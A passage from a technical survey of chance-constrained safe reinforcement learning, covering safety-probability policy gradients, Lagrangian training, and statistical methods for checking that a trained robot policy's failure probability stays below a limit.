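Here each score is weighted by the reward from that step onwards. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the average score in any state is zero. Rewards earned before an action are already fixed when the policy acts, so their product with the score also averages to zero and they can be left out.

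G is the product of the safety flag bₜ and an indicator that all later states are safe. Past safety is therefore a factor in G, so it doesn't drop out as a term in a sum would. If the robot has already hit a wall, bₜ = 0 and its later actions get no credit for safety, even if every later state is safe.

The policies that Chen and colleagues train take only the current state as input, so they cannot behave differently after a violation, even though the gradient depends on whether one has occurred. Adding the flag to the input would remove this restriction without changing the formula.

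### Two estimators

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the gradient. The first, SPG-REINFORCE, combines "safe policy gradient" with the name of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that weights scores by observed returns. It uses the formula above with one trajectory in place of the average. After an unsafe trajectory, G is 0, so only the reward part of the update changes the policy. This is a problem early in training, when a new policy may be safe in only one episode out of 100 and the other 99 contribute nothing to the safety gradient.

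SPG-Actor-Critic replaces the indicator of future safety with its probability:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where Q(s, a) is the probability that all later states are safe if the policy takes action a in state s. This has the same average as SPG-REINFORCE. If a trajectory first becomes unsafe at step 15, it still contributes 15 terms, one for each action before the violation.

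In practice Q is unknown and must be learned, and errors in the learned Q can bias the gradient. For their navigation task, Chen and colleagues model Q as an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle and fit its two parameters to observed outcomes. This distance must be measured after the move. If Q depended only on the robot's position before the move, it would be the same for every action, and its product with the score would average to zero.

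Chen and colleagues expect the estimates from SPG-Actor-Critic to vary less from one trajectory to the next. Their theorem compares only the sum of the weights G with the sum of the weights bₜQ and leaves out the scores, so, as they acknowledge, the lower variance of the full estimator remains an intuition. Averaging over the future cannot increase the variance of the term for any single time step, even with the score included. But the terms for different steps are correlated, and scores can be negative, so the variance of their sum may increase or decrease.

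The order reverses in a small example. Suppose a robot makes two moves, each fast or careful with probability 0.5, and fails only if both are fast. The four possible trajectories are equally likely. A single parameter controls both choices, and the score is 0.5 for a fast move and −0.5 for a careful one. SPG-Actor-Critic uses the exact value of Q.

| Moves | Outcome | SPG-REINFORCE | SPG-Actor-Critic |
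|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | failure | 0 | 0.25 |
| fast, careful | safe | 0 | −0.25 |
| careful, fast | safe | 0 | 0 |
| careful, careful | safe | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Variance | | 0.188 | 0.219 |

Both estimators average to the true gradient. The variances in the theorem follow the predicted order, at 0.375 for SPG-Actor-Critic and 0.75 for SPG-REINFORCE. Experiments are needed to tell whether the learned version helps on a real task.

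### Updating the policy and the price together

The training loop of Chen and colleagues alternates between the policy and the price. It simulates a trajectory, estimates the gradient of the return and the gradient of the safety probability, and moves θ along the first plus λ times the second. Then it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda-\eta_\lambda\,\big(G-(1-\delta)\big)\big\},$$

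where η_λ is the learning rate of the price. With δ = 0.05, a safe trajectory lowers λ by 0.05η_λ and a failed one raises it by 0.95η_λ, so one failure offsets 19 safe trajectories. On average, λ stays level when one trajectory in 20 fails.

Taking the maximum with zero breaks this balance when λ is small. If λ is zero, further safe trajectories leave it there, so the next failure raises λ by the same amount however many successes came before it.

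Learning the multiplier λ this way can take a long time. Chen and colleagues set η_λ = 0.002 in their navigation task and start from λ = 0. If a quarter of trajectories fail, λ rises by an average of 0.0004 per trajectory, so it takes about 50,000 trajectories to reach 20.

Their theory assumes a more demanding loop, which improves the policy at each price until its Lagrangian is within ε of the maximum. For δ below one half, the expected gap between the dual value D and the lowest bound found in k rounds is then at most

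$$\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{2\eta_\lambda k}+\frac{\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2}{2}+\varepsilon,$$

where λ₀ is the starting price and λ\* the price that attains D. If λ\* is 20, the first two terms come to about 0.4 after 250,000 rounds with the settings above. But each round contains a complete optimisation, and gradient steps on a non-convex problem may never come within ε of the best policy. The experiments instead update the policy once per round, which the theorems do not cover. Even for the idealised loop, the guarantees for return and safety hold only on average over the iterations.

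Chow and colleagues also alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. Since they minimise cost, they use gradient descent on the Lagrangian for the policy and gradient ascent for the multiplier. For a chance constraint, the identity above gives each trajectory a weight equal to its total cost, plus λ if the trajectory is a failure. The multiplier rises when the observed share of failures is above the limit and falls when it is below.

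Their convergence proof puts the updates on different timescales, each with its own learning rate. In such a scheme, the multiplier's rate shrinks faster than the policy's, so the policy nearly settles for one value of the multiplier before that value changes much. For example, the rates at step k could be k^−0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier. At step 100,000, the policy's rate is then 100 times the multiplier's, and the ratio keeps growing. In Chen and colleagues' navigation task, by contrast, the two rates are constant at 0.02 and 0.002, so the ratio is always 10.

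Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change in θ can improve. The proof assumes that every trajectory ends within a fixed time, that action probabilities vary smoothly with θ, and that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. The result holds only in the limit of infinite training and doesn't specify how many trajectories are needed to reach a good enough policy.

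### Why rare failures make learning slow

Because the average score is zero, subtracting a constant from G leaves the average gradient unchanged. Such a constant is called a baseline. With a baseline of 1, the formula becomes

$$\nabla S(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[(1-G)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

With the baseline, only failed trajectories contribute to the gradient estimate. In SPG-REINFORCE, only safe trajectories contribute, but both estimators have the same average. If a policy fails 1% of the time, its safe trajectories contribute large terms to SPG-REINFORCE that almost cancel out, leaving mostly noise. The baseline removes this noise, but then only about one trajectory in 100 provides information about the constraint.

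The robot with one move left from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Its fast move fails with probability 0.1 and its careful move never fails. If it picks each with probability 0.5 and their scores are again 0.5 and −0.5, the true gradient is −0.025.

- SPG-REINFORCE needs about 380 trajectories before the standard error of its estimate is as small as the gradient itself.
- With a baseline of 1, it needs 19.
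- SPG-Actor-Critic with the exact Q and no baseline needs about 360, so replacing the outcome with its probability achieves little by itself.
- If SPG-Actor-Critic also subtracts 0.95, the average safety in that state, the estimate is exact after one trajectory.

The last result depends on the task having a single move, but it shows that a learned safety probability is most useful with a baseline. Chen and colleagues present both estimators without one.

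Even with a baseline, a safer policy needs more episodes per update because it fails less often. If a reliable gradient estimate takes 100 failed trajectories, a policy that fails 5% of the time needs about 2,000 episodes per update, one that fails 1% of the time needs 10,000, and one that fails 0.01% of the time needs a million. Without the baseline, the number of episodes grows roughly with 1/δ² instead of 1/δ, because the gradient shrinks with the failure probability while the noise stays about the same size.

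The shortage of failures also affects learning Q. A network trained on almost no failures will predict a safety probability close to 1 for every action, so its predictions won't distinguish careful actions from dangerous ones. The multiplier λ also becomes more erratic. At δ = 0.01, one failure raises λ as much as 99 safe trajectories lower it.

### The experiments of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on three kinds of simulated task. The first was navigation on a 10 × 10 square with five obstacles. The robot chose its velocity at random around a learned mean, a weighted combination of 441 bell-shaped functions spread over the square. It earned more reward the closer it stayed to the goal, and the required safety level was 0.95. They trained each method for 250,000 episodes in each of five runs.

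With both estimators, the running average of safety approached 0.95 and the returns were similar. SPG-Actor-Critic reached the target faster and varied less between runs, as the intuition behind the theorem suggests. However, the average Lagrange multiplier settled at about 20 for SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 for SPG-Actor-Critic. If both had found the same optimum with unbiased gradients, one would expect similar multipliers. Errors in the learned Q may explain the difference, or the two methods may have reached different local optima.

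Chen and colleagues also trained navigation policies at a range of fixed weights on safety and evaluated each over 500 episodes. Rewarding whole safe trajectories gave higher returns than rewarding each safe step, at the same level of safety. They found the same pattern with one large obstacle, a longer episode and a simpler policy.

In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task, the spacecraft's speed had to stay below 0.9 throughout the descent with probability 0.95. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers. Each method was trained ten times, and each run was scored by how many of 200 test landings were safe from start to finish.

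| Method | Average safety |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

Only SPG-Actor-Critic reached the 95% target on average. It also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy. SPG-REINFORCE had about the same return as the expected-cost method and was safer. SPG-Actor-Critic exceeded the target by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to show that the trained policies meet the constraint. Showing that requires a separate statistical check.

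The third test used two robot navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark. The comparison methods were DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and a Lagrangian version of DDPG that constrains the expected cost. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and evaluated each final policy five times.

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
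|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| DDPG with expected-cost constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

SPG-Actor-Critic had a higher average return and higher average safety than the expected-cost method on both tasks. On PointGoal1, the difference in return is small compared with the spread. On CarGoal1, the spreads in safety are so large that the averages are misleading. If the spreads are standard deviations, 79.88 ± 39.94 fits four fifths of the results being near 100% and the rest near zero, and 89.38 ± 29.81 fits nine tenths being near 100% and the rest near zero. The advantage of SPG-Actor-Critic on this task would then come from avoiding one or two disastrous training runs out of ten, which could be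 luck.

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the safety percentages in this table. The percentages may be the share of fully safe episodes, as in Lunar Lander, or the average share of safe steps. The second is a much weaker requirement, so the percentages may not measure the joint constraint.

### Training with a running budget

Lu and Yi (September 2026) apply the same identity to a limit on the probability that discounted cost exceeds a budget. Their policy class can use the remaining budget and the time as well as the state. To keep the set of budgets finite, they round the starting budget down and every cost up, and they stop counting after H steps, with an allowance for later costs. A trajectory that passes this stricter test always satisfies the original budget. The gradient of the rounded failure probability q is

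$$\nabla q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\chi\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,t,z_t)\Big],$$

where z is the rounded remaining budget and χ is 1 if the trajectory exceeds it. This has the form of the baseline version above, so only failures contribute.

The return is a sum over infinitely many steps, so Lu and Yi end each reward trajectory at random, continuing after every step with probability γ. They take only the reward at the stopping time and multiply it by the sum of the scores up to that point. The product is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of (1 − γ)V.

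To reduce noise, the algorithm occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch of trajectories. In between, it estimates how much the gradient has changed since the last update and adds that change to the previous estimate. Successive policies are almost the same, so the change is small and a small batch is enough to estimate it. The algorithm can also use each new trajectory to estimate the old policy's gradient, by weighting it by the ratio of its probabilities under the old and new policies. The unknown transition probabilities cancel out of this ratio.

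The algorithm replaces the adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty of fixed strength β on the amount by which q exceeds its limit. The penalty has zero slope at the limit, so training tends to settle with q slightly above the limit. Lu and Yi therefore train against a limit of δ − 2ρ, where ρ is a small safety margin. Under smoothness and boundedness conditions, they bound the number of samples needed to reach an approximate stationary point, where the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum nearly hold. This point may not be the global optimum. The bound grows with the inverse cube of the required accuracy.

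Their test of this algorithm has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action. The safe action earns 0.45 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.002. The risky actions earn between 0.72 and 0.87 and lead to the bad state with probabilities between 0.014 and 0.040. With γ = 0.95 and a budget of 0.5, a trajectory fails if it reaches the bad state within the first 13 steps. δ is 0.13. The policy has eight parameters, one for each state, and doesn't depend on the budget or the time.

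Training took 250,000 updates and 168 million trajectories. The return rose from 4.167 to 4.362, and the final policy had a true failure probability of 0.1277. This is above the training limit of 0.123 but below 0.13, so the margin was large enough. The trained policy earned less than the best deterministic policy, which Lu and Yi found by checking all 256 (4.404), and less than a random policy found by numerical search (4.510). This was a single training run on a very small problem.

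The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all the updates, so Lu and Yi drew one at random and got the policy from update 59,611. It earned 4.295, failed with probability 0.1260, and passed a separate check on new trajectories.

In the same problem, learning a model took fewer samples. Lu and Yi's other algorithm samples transitions from every state-action pair, estimates their probabilities, and calculates each policy's failure probability under the most pessimistic model consistent with the data. With 128 million transitions, it earned 4.400 on average over 150 trials. The sampled-gradient method used 168 million whole trajectories and earned less. The model-based algorithm returned no policy with 1,000 samples per pair, but with 5,000 or more it returned a feasible policy in every trial.

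Lu and Yi also ran the model-based algorithm on a simulated power network where a battery had to limit line overloads. With 5,000 samples for each of 880 state–action pairs, or 4.4 million transitions, it picked the best of 145 candidate policies in all 60 trials. But the algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state and a list of policies short enough to search. Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general, even when the transition probabilities are known, so an efficient exact method for large problems is unlikely to exist. Sampled gradients avoid this search, but their guarantee is only local.

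## How many extra trajectories does it take to check the constraint?

To check a trained policy, the designer freezes its parameters, runs it n more times, and counts the trajectories that contain a violation. If the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, each one is like a toss of the same biased coin. The number of failures k then follows a binomial distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(k\text{ failures})=\binom{n}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k},$$

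where q is the policy's true failure probability. Neither the robot nor the task appears in this formula. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, therefore apply the same bounds to any policy, whatever method produced it and however complex the robot is.

### Two different percentages

Suppose a drone may crash on at most δ = 1% of its flights, and the designer wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The 95% confidence level means that if many designers each tested a policy that crashes on more than 1% of flights, at most 5% of them would accept it by mistake. We write α for this error rate, so the confidence level is 1 − α.

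The designer sets δ according to how much harm a crash does, and α according to how bad it would be to accept an unsafe policy. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a test procedure for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but can't inspect it.

Most of the policies that pass a test at 95% confidence can still be unsafe. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 policies, of which 990 crash on slightly more than 1% of flights and 10 almost never crash. The test could accept about 50 of the unsafe policies, so even if it also accepted all 10 safe ones, about five out of six accepted policies would be unsafe.

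### A test that allows no failures

The cheapest test accepts a policy only if all n trajectories are safe. A policy with failure probability q passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For an unsafe policy, q is above δ, so this probability is below (1 − δ)ⁿ. The designer needs (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)} .$$

| Allowed failure probability δ | Trajectories at 95% confidence | Trajectories at 99% confidence |
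|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, n is close to 3/δ. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trajectories, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

If the constraint is a budget on total cost, the designer can also use the measured costs. By the same argument, the largest total cost among 299 trajectories is an upper bound on the 99th percentile, with 95% confidence. Vincent and colleagues' version of this test accepts a policy if the bound is within the budget. It needs the same minimum number of trajectories as counting failures, and it also shows how close the policy came to the budget.

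The zero-failure test rejects many safe policies. With δ = 1% and 299 trajectories, a policy that fails 0.1% of the time passes in 74% of tests, but one that fails 0.5% of the time passes in only 22%. A policy that fails 0.9% of the time, which is still within the limit, passes in 7%.

### When some trajectories fail

A longer test can tolerate some failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures in n trajectories would still have a probability of at least α. For k < n, it is the value q̄ that solves

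$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\bar q^{\,j}(1-\bar q)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

Statistical software computes q̄ as the 1 − α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The policy passes if q̄ ≤ δ. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − q̄)ⁿ = α, which is the earlier zero-failure rule. With 1,000 trajectories and 4 failures, the observed rate is 0.4% and the bound is 0.91%, so the policy meets a 1% limit with 95% confidence. A fifth failure would raise the bound to 1.05%, and the policy would no longer pass.

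The bound is exact, meaning that its error rate is at most α for every n and q. The common approximation, the observed rate plus a multiple of its standard error, has no such guarantee and works worst near zero. After 20 safe trajectories, it gives an upper bound of 0%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 14%. Vincent and colleagues note that no method improves on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound unless it adds artificial randomness to the result. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) addresses the same problem for robot policies, where the aim is to get the tightest lower bound on the success rate from as few runs as possible.

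Vincent and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated four-legged robot that failed if its body left a normal height range. They repeated a test of 100 trajectories 1,000 times, allowing an error rate of 20%. Some of the bounds fell below the true failure probability, but no more often than the theory allows.

A policy close to the limit needs many more test trajectories. The next table shows roughly how many give a policy a 90% chance of passing at δ = 1% and 95% confidence.

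| True failure probability | Trajectories | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.5% | about 2,500 | 17 |
| 0.9% | about 81,000 | about 760 |

Lagrangian training tends to produce policies of the last kind. When greater safety reduces reward, the best policy has a failure probability of exactly δ, so it passes at most 5% of tests, however many trajectories they use. The designer therefore has to train against a stricter limit than the one in the test. Training against 0.5% instead of 0.9% would cut the test from about 81,000 trajectories to 2,500, but would also reduce the reward somewhat.

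Estimating the failure probability is a harder task than showing that it is below a limit. The observed rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error, and setting that to 10% gives

$$n=\frac{1-q}{0.1^{2}\,q}.$$

For q = 1%, this is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900 trajectories. For q = 0.1%, it is 99,900. The precision comes from the number of failures, which is about 100 in both cases.

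These formulas also show how much a published evaluation can establish. For the Lunar Lander results in the previous section, Chen and colleagues tested each trained policy on 200 episodes against a target of 95% safety. Near that target, the standard error of the observed safety rate is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or about 1.5 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that it met the target, a policy could fail in at most 4 episodes (98% observed safety). A policy with 9 failures has an observed safety of 95.5%, but the upper bound on its failure probability is 7.7%, above the 5% allowed.

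Pooling the ten training runs of the best method gives 2,000 episodes with an average safety of 95.3%. The upper bound on the average failure probability is then about 5.6%, still above 5%. The pooled figure also describes the training method rather than the single policy a designer would deploy.

### Why training trajectories cannot serve

Trajectories from training can't replace the test, even if there are hundreds of thousands of them, because most came from earlier versions of the policy with different failure probabilities. The failure rate over the last 10,000 episodes is an average over thousands of policies, and the final policy may be better or worse than that average.

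The final policy also depends on those trajectories. Each update makes the actions in past failures less likely, so the policy may avoid the particular accidents in its training data without becoming equally safe elsewhere. The failure rate estimated from that data would then be too low.

Stopping rules add a third problem. Suppose a designer stops training as soon as 299 consecutive trajectories are safe and counts this as passing the test. Even if the policy fails 2% of the time and never improves, such a run appears after about 21,000 trajectories on average. Chen and colleagues trained their navigation policy for 250,000 episodes, long enough for several such runs.

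All three problems disappear if the designer fixes the policy and the number of test trajectories before collecting new data. Because the policy is fixed given the training data, each new trajectory violates the constraint independently and with the same probability.

### Testing several checkpoints

Training programs usually save the policy at regular intervals. If the designer tests ten of these checkpoints at 95% confidence and all ten are slightly unsafe, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Picking the checkpoint with the best test result leads to the same error, because the best result is partly luck, but the error is harder to notice.

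The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With ten checkpoints, each test has an error rate of 0.5%, and the chance of accepting any unsafe checkpoint is at most 5%. The zero-failure test at δ = 1% then needs 528 trajectories per checkpoint instead of 299, for a total of 5,280. With 100 checkpoints, it needs 757 per checkpoint, for a total of 75,700.

It usually takes less sampling to choose one checkpoint by any method, including by its training record, and then test only that one on 299 new trajectories. If it fails, the designer can't retrain and repeat the test at the same confidence level, because with enough attempts an unsafe policy would pass. One solution is to allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second, halving the rate each time, so that the total is at most 5%. The first attempt then needs 368 safe trajectories and the second needs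 437.

Vincent and colleagues criticise earlier work that picked the least risky of several controllers without correcting for the selection. The same issue arises for planners that estimate risk while they search. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses simulated trajectories in such a search, but its statistical guarantee covers only one fixed sequence of policies. A plan chosen from many candidates needs either a correction or a fresh test.

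The correction can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues tested policies under nine combinations of noise in the robot's observations and actions, with 10,000 episodes for each. An episode failed if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a cost budget, and the failure rate was limited to 5%. In one combination, a policy trained with a Lagrangian method failed in 4.64% of episodes, but the corrected upper bound was 5.14%, so the procedure rejected the policy for those conditions. The published bounds match an overall confidence level of 90%. At that level, an uncorrected test would have given a bound of about 4.9% and accepted the policy.

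### The certificate of September 2026

Lu and Yi build such a check into their training algorithm. It tests the rounded, finite version of their budget constraint from the previous section. With a budget of d, a small allowance ω for late costs and a unit η for counting, they set

$$H=\Big\lceil\frac{\ln\big(1/((1-\gamma)\omega)\big)}{1-\gamma}\Big\rceil,\qquad b_0=\Big\lfloor\frac{d-\omega}{\eta}\Big\rfloor,\qquad w_t=\Big\lceil\frac{\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)}{\eta}\Big\rceil .$$

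The test starts with b₀ units, subtracts w_t at each step, and counts the trajectory as a failure if the balance falls below zero within H steps. Otherwise, the costs in those steps add up to at most ηb₀, which is at most d − ω. Each cost is at most 1, so the costs after step H add up to at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is at most ω. The infinite total for a trajectory that passes is therefore at most d, so the true failure probability can't exceed the one the test measures.

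In the small test problem, γ = 0.95, d = 0.5, and both ω and η are about 0.0004, which gives H = 217 and a starting balance of 1,279 units. A visit to the bad state uses 1,315 units at step 13, which exceeds the balance, and 1,249 units at step 14, which does not. Without rounding, the discounted costs are 0.513 and 0.488, so rounding doesn't change the result here, but it can in other problems. A total cost of 0.4998 is within the original budget but fails the rounded test, so a policy whose costs often end just below the budget may look unsafe.

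After training against δ − 2ρ, with a safety margin of ρ = 0.0035, the algorithm fixes one candidate policy and runs it on

$$M=\Big\lceil\frac{2\ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^{2}}\Big\rceil$$

new trajectories, where m is the number of constraints and 1 − ζ is the confidence level. For one constraint and 95% confidence, M is 602,267. The algorithm accepts the policy if the observed failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ. In the experiment, the observed rate was 0.126168. Adding 0.00175 gives 0.127918, which is below δ = 0.13, so the policy passed.

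If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns UNRESOLVED, which means the data are not enough to show that the policy is safe. The policy may exceed the limit, or it may be safe but too close to the limit for a test of this size. Lu and Yi prove that a policy with a measured failure probability of at most δ − ρ passes with probability at least 1 − ζ, but they do not prove that training will produce such a policy.

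The check used about 0.4% as many trajectories as the training run of 168 million, but it could have used far fewer. The margin ρ/2 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages that does not become tighter when failures are rare. With the same data, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 0.1269. This policy would have had a 90% chance of passing a Clopper–Pearson test with about 60,000 trajectories. The difference grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 1% and 95% confidence, if no trajectories fail, a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs 14,979 of them, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson.

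### Importance sampling and splitting

For very small δ, ordinary sampling wastes almost every trajectory on a safe run. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for the change. If p(τ) is the original probability of a trajectory and g(τ) is its probability in the altered simulator, then

$$q=\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\tau\text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(\tau)}{g(\tau)}\Big],$$

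provided that every failure possible under p is also possible under g. Suppose a drone crashes only when a gust hits it at take-off, which happens on 0.1% of flights. The designer simulates a gust on half of the flights and gives each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A relative standard error of 10% then takes 100 flights instead of 99,900.

This works so well because the designer knows the cause of every crash. Suppose a sensor fault causes as many crashes as gusts do, but is very rare in the altered simulator. The formula is still correct on average, but almost every test contains no sensor fault and gives an estimate of half the true value, with a small apparent error. Sampling half of the flights from the original simulator limits every weight to 2 and reduces this danger. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted outcomes, because they are not simple successes and failures.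 Other bounds do, but they need a limit on the weights.

Lu and Yi estimate gradients using probability ratios, which could in principle also let a designer reuse trajectories from an earlier policy in the test. But each ratio is a product over all steps, so it can vary widely. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions with probability 0.6 and the new one picks each with probability 0.5. After 100 steps, the average squared ratio is about 59, so 59 old trajectories are worth roughly one new one. Reweighting the old trajectories also doesn't remove the bias that arises if the designer used them to choose the new policy. Lu and Yi's safety check uses only fresh trajectories.

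Splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare stages. To estimate the probability of hitting a wall, the designer can record how often the robot comes within 2 metres of it, how often it then comes within 1 metre, and how often it then hits the wall. The simulator saves the states in which the robot crosses each distance and starts many new runs from them. If each stage has a probability of 10%, the failure probability is 0.1³ = 0.1%. In the ideal case, where all saved states are equally dangerous, 2,700 runs per stage give a relative standard error of about 10%. This takes 8,100 partial trajectories in total, compared with 99,900 complete ones without splitting.

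Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, randomness after the restart, and a measure of how close the system is to failing. It helps little if failures happen without warning, as with a sudden sensor fault. In the robot experiments of Vincent and colleagues, only the starting state was random. The physics was deterministic and the action sequences were fixed, so copies of a saved state would all have followed the same path.

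### Scenario optimisation and learned models

Scenario optimisation combines training and checking. The designer draws N random scenarios, such as complete sequences of wind gusts, and finds the best policy that is safe in all of them. Suppose the policy has m adjustable parameters and the safe parameter values form a convex set in each scenario. Under some technical conditions, the probability that the chosen policy's failure probability exceeds δ is at most

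$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{i}\delta^{i}(1-\delta)^{N-i}.$$

With a single parameter, the bound is (1 − δ)ᴺ, so 299 scenarios are enough for δ = 1% at 95% confidence, as in the zero-failure test. The same guarantee takes about 1,310 scenarios with 8 parameters and about 105,000 with 1,000. The training data can serve as the check here because a convex problem with few parameters limits how closely the policy can adapt to the data.

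Neural-network policies usually meet neither condition. They have many parameters, and the safe parameter values do not generally form a convex set, as in the example of the drone and the pillar. GS and colleagues mention a related method that uses scenario optimisation to build a barrier certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. They consider this method impractical for a buyer who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions.

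A learned model of the environment can also reduce the number of real trajectories needed, if its errors have a known bound. The model-based algorithm of Lu and Yi, described in the previous section, uses the most pessimistic transition probabilities that fit its data. If the true probabilities also fit the data, this gives an upper bound on the failure probability of every deterministic policy in the class at once. The bound holds even for a policy that the designer chooses after seeing the data, so the designer doesn't need to correct for the number of candidates.

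In the power-network task, the algorithm returned UNRESOLVED in every trial with up to 1,000 samples per pair. With 1,500 samples per pair, or 1.32 million transitions in total, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. All 599 policies it returned across all sample sizes satisfied the constraint. The guarantee assumes a finite table of states and a known limit on how many different states can follow each action. A neural-network model of a robot's surroundings usually has no comparable bound on its errors.

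### What a simulated test covers

A test in a simulator bounds the failure probability in that simulator. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, and acknowledge that this never quite holds. Their bounds also apply to learned simulators under the same assumption, and to repeated runs of a physical robot.

More simulated trajectories can't correct an error in the simulator. Let v be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. The real failure probability can then be as high as the simulated one plus v. If v may be 2%, no number of simulated trajectories can show that the real failure probability is at most 1%. Even an error of up to 0.1% in the transition probabilities at each of 20 steps can add up to 2% over the trajectory. Vincent and colleagues extend their bounds to allow for a stated difference between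 simulator and reality, but the designer still has to justify the size of that difference.

Moderate changes in the simulator can have large effects. In one experiment by GS and colleagues, a policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed in 0.81% of 10,000 episodes without noise, and the upper bound on its failure probability was 1.04%. When its observations had noise of intensity 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, it failed in 91% of episodes. Almost all of these failures were unfinished tasks rather than broken safety budgets, but both count as failures under the test's definition. GS and colleagues therefore issue a separate result for each noise level, so a buyer knows the conditions under which the policy passed.

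### High-confidence bounds on expected cost

Seldonian algorithms also separate training from checking. They typically split the data in two, use one part to choose a candidate and the other to test it, and return "no solution found" if the test fails. This resembles Lu and Yi's procedure, but Seldonian methods for reinforcement learning often bound an expected return or cost, frequently using importance sampling on data from an older policy.

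A high-confidence bound on an expected cost does not limit the failure probability to the same value. A test could show with 95% confidence that policies X and Y from the first section each average less than 0.25 unsafe steps per episode, even though X fails in 1% of episodes and Y in 20%. If the designer sets the cost to 1 for a failed trajectory and 0 for a safe one, the expected cost is the failure probability, and the same test checks a chance constraint.

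Failure probabilities are also easier to bound tightly, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. A bound on an average return or cost must allow for rare extreme values, so it needs a known range and is loose when that range is wide. GS and colleagues calculated both kinds of bound for a policy from 10,000 episodes of a simulated navigation task. The observed failure rate was 2.87%, with an upper bound of 3.28%. The average return was 21.72, but its lower bound was −278.27.

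## Can an easier constraint stand in for the probability?

A strict enough limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the failure probability. It then serves as a surrogate constraint, an easier one that replaces the chance constraint. A surrogate is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint. Conservative surrogates usually reduce the return because they also exclude some policies that meet the chance constraint.

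### Adding up the risk of each step

The simplest surrogate comes from Boole's inequality, or the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a trajectory, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\text{ is unsafe})\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

where U is the number of unsafe steps. If U averages at most δ, the failure probability is also at most δ. This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so standard algorithms apply and the policy doesn't need the safety flag.

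The bound overestimates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed trajectory. It is nearly exact when violations are short and isolated. For example, twenty independent steps with a risk of 0.05% each give a bound of 1%, and the true failure probability is 0.995%. But if a robot that leaves the safe set stays outside for ten steps on average, a policy that meets the surrogate for δ = 1% can fail in at most 0.1% of episodes. For policy X from the first section, whose one failure in 100 episodes lasts all 20 steps, the bound is 20% but the true failure probability is 1%. The bound is also 20% for policy Y, where it is exact because no episode has more than one unsafe step.

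Chen and colleagues write the same surrogate as a limit on the average share of safe steps. A trajectory has T + 1 states, so this share is 1 − E[U]/(T + 1), and E[U] ≤ δ becomes

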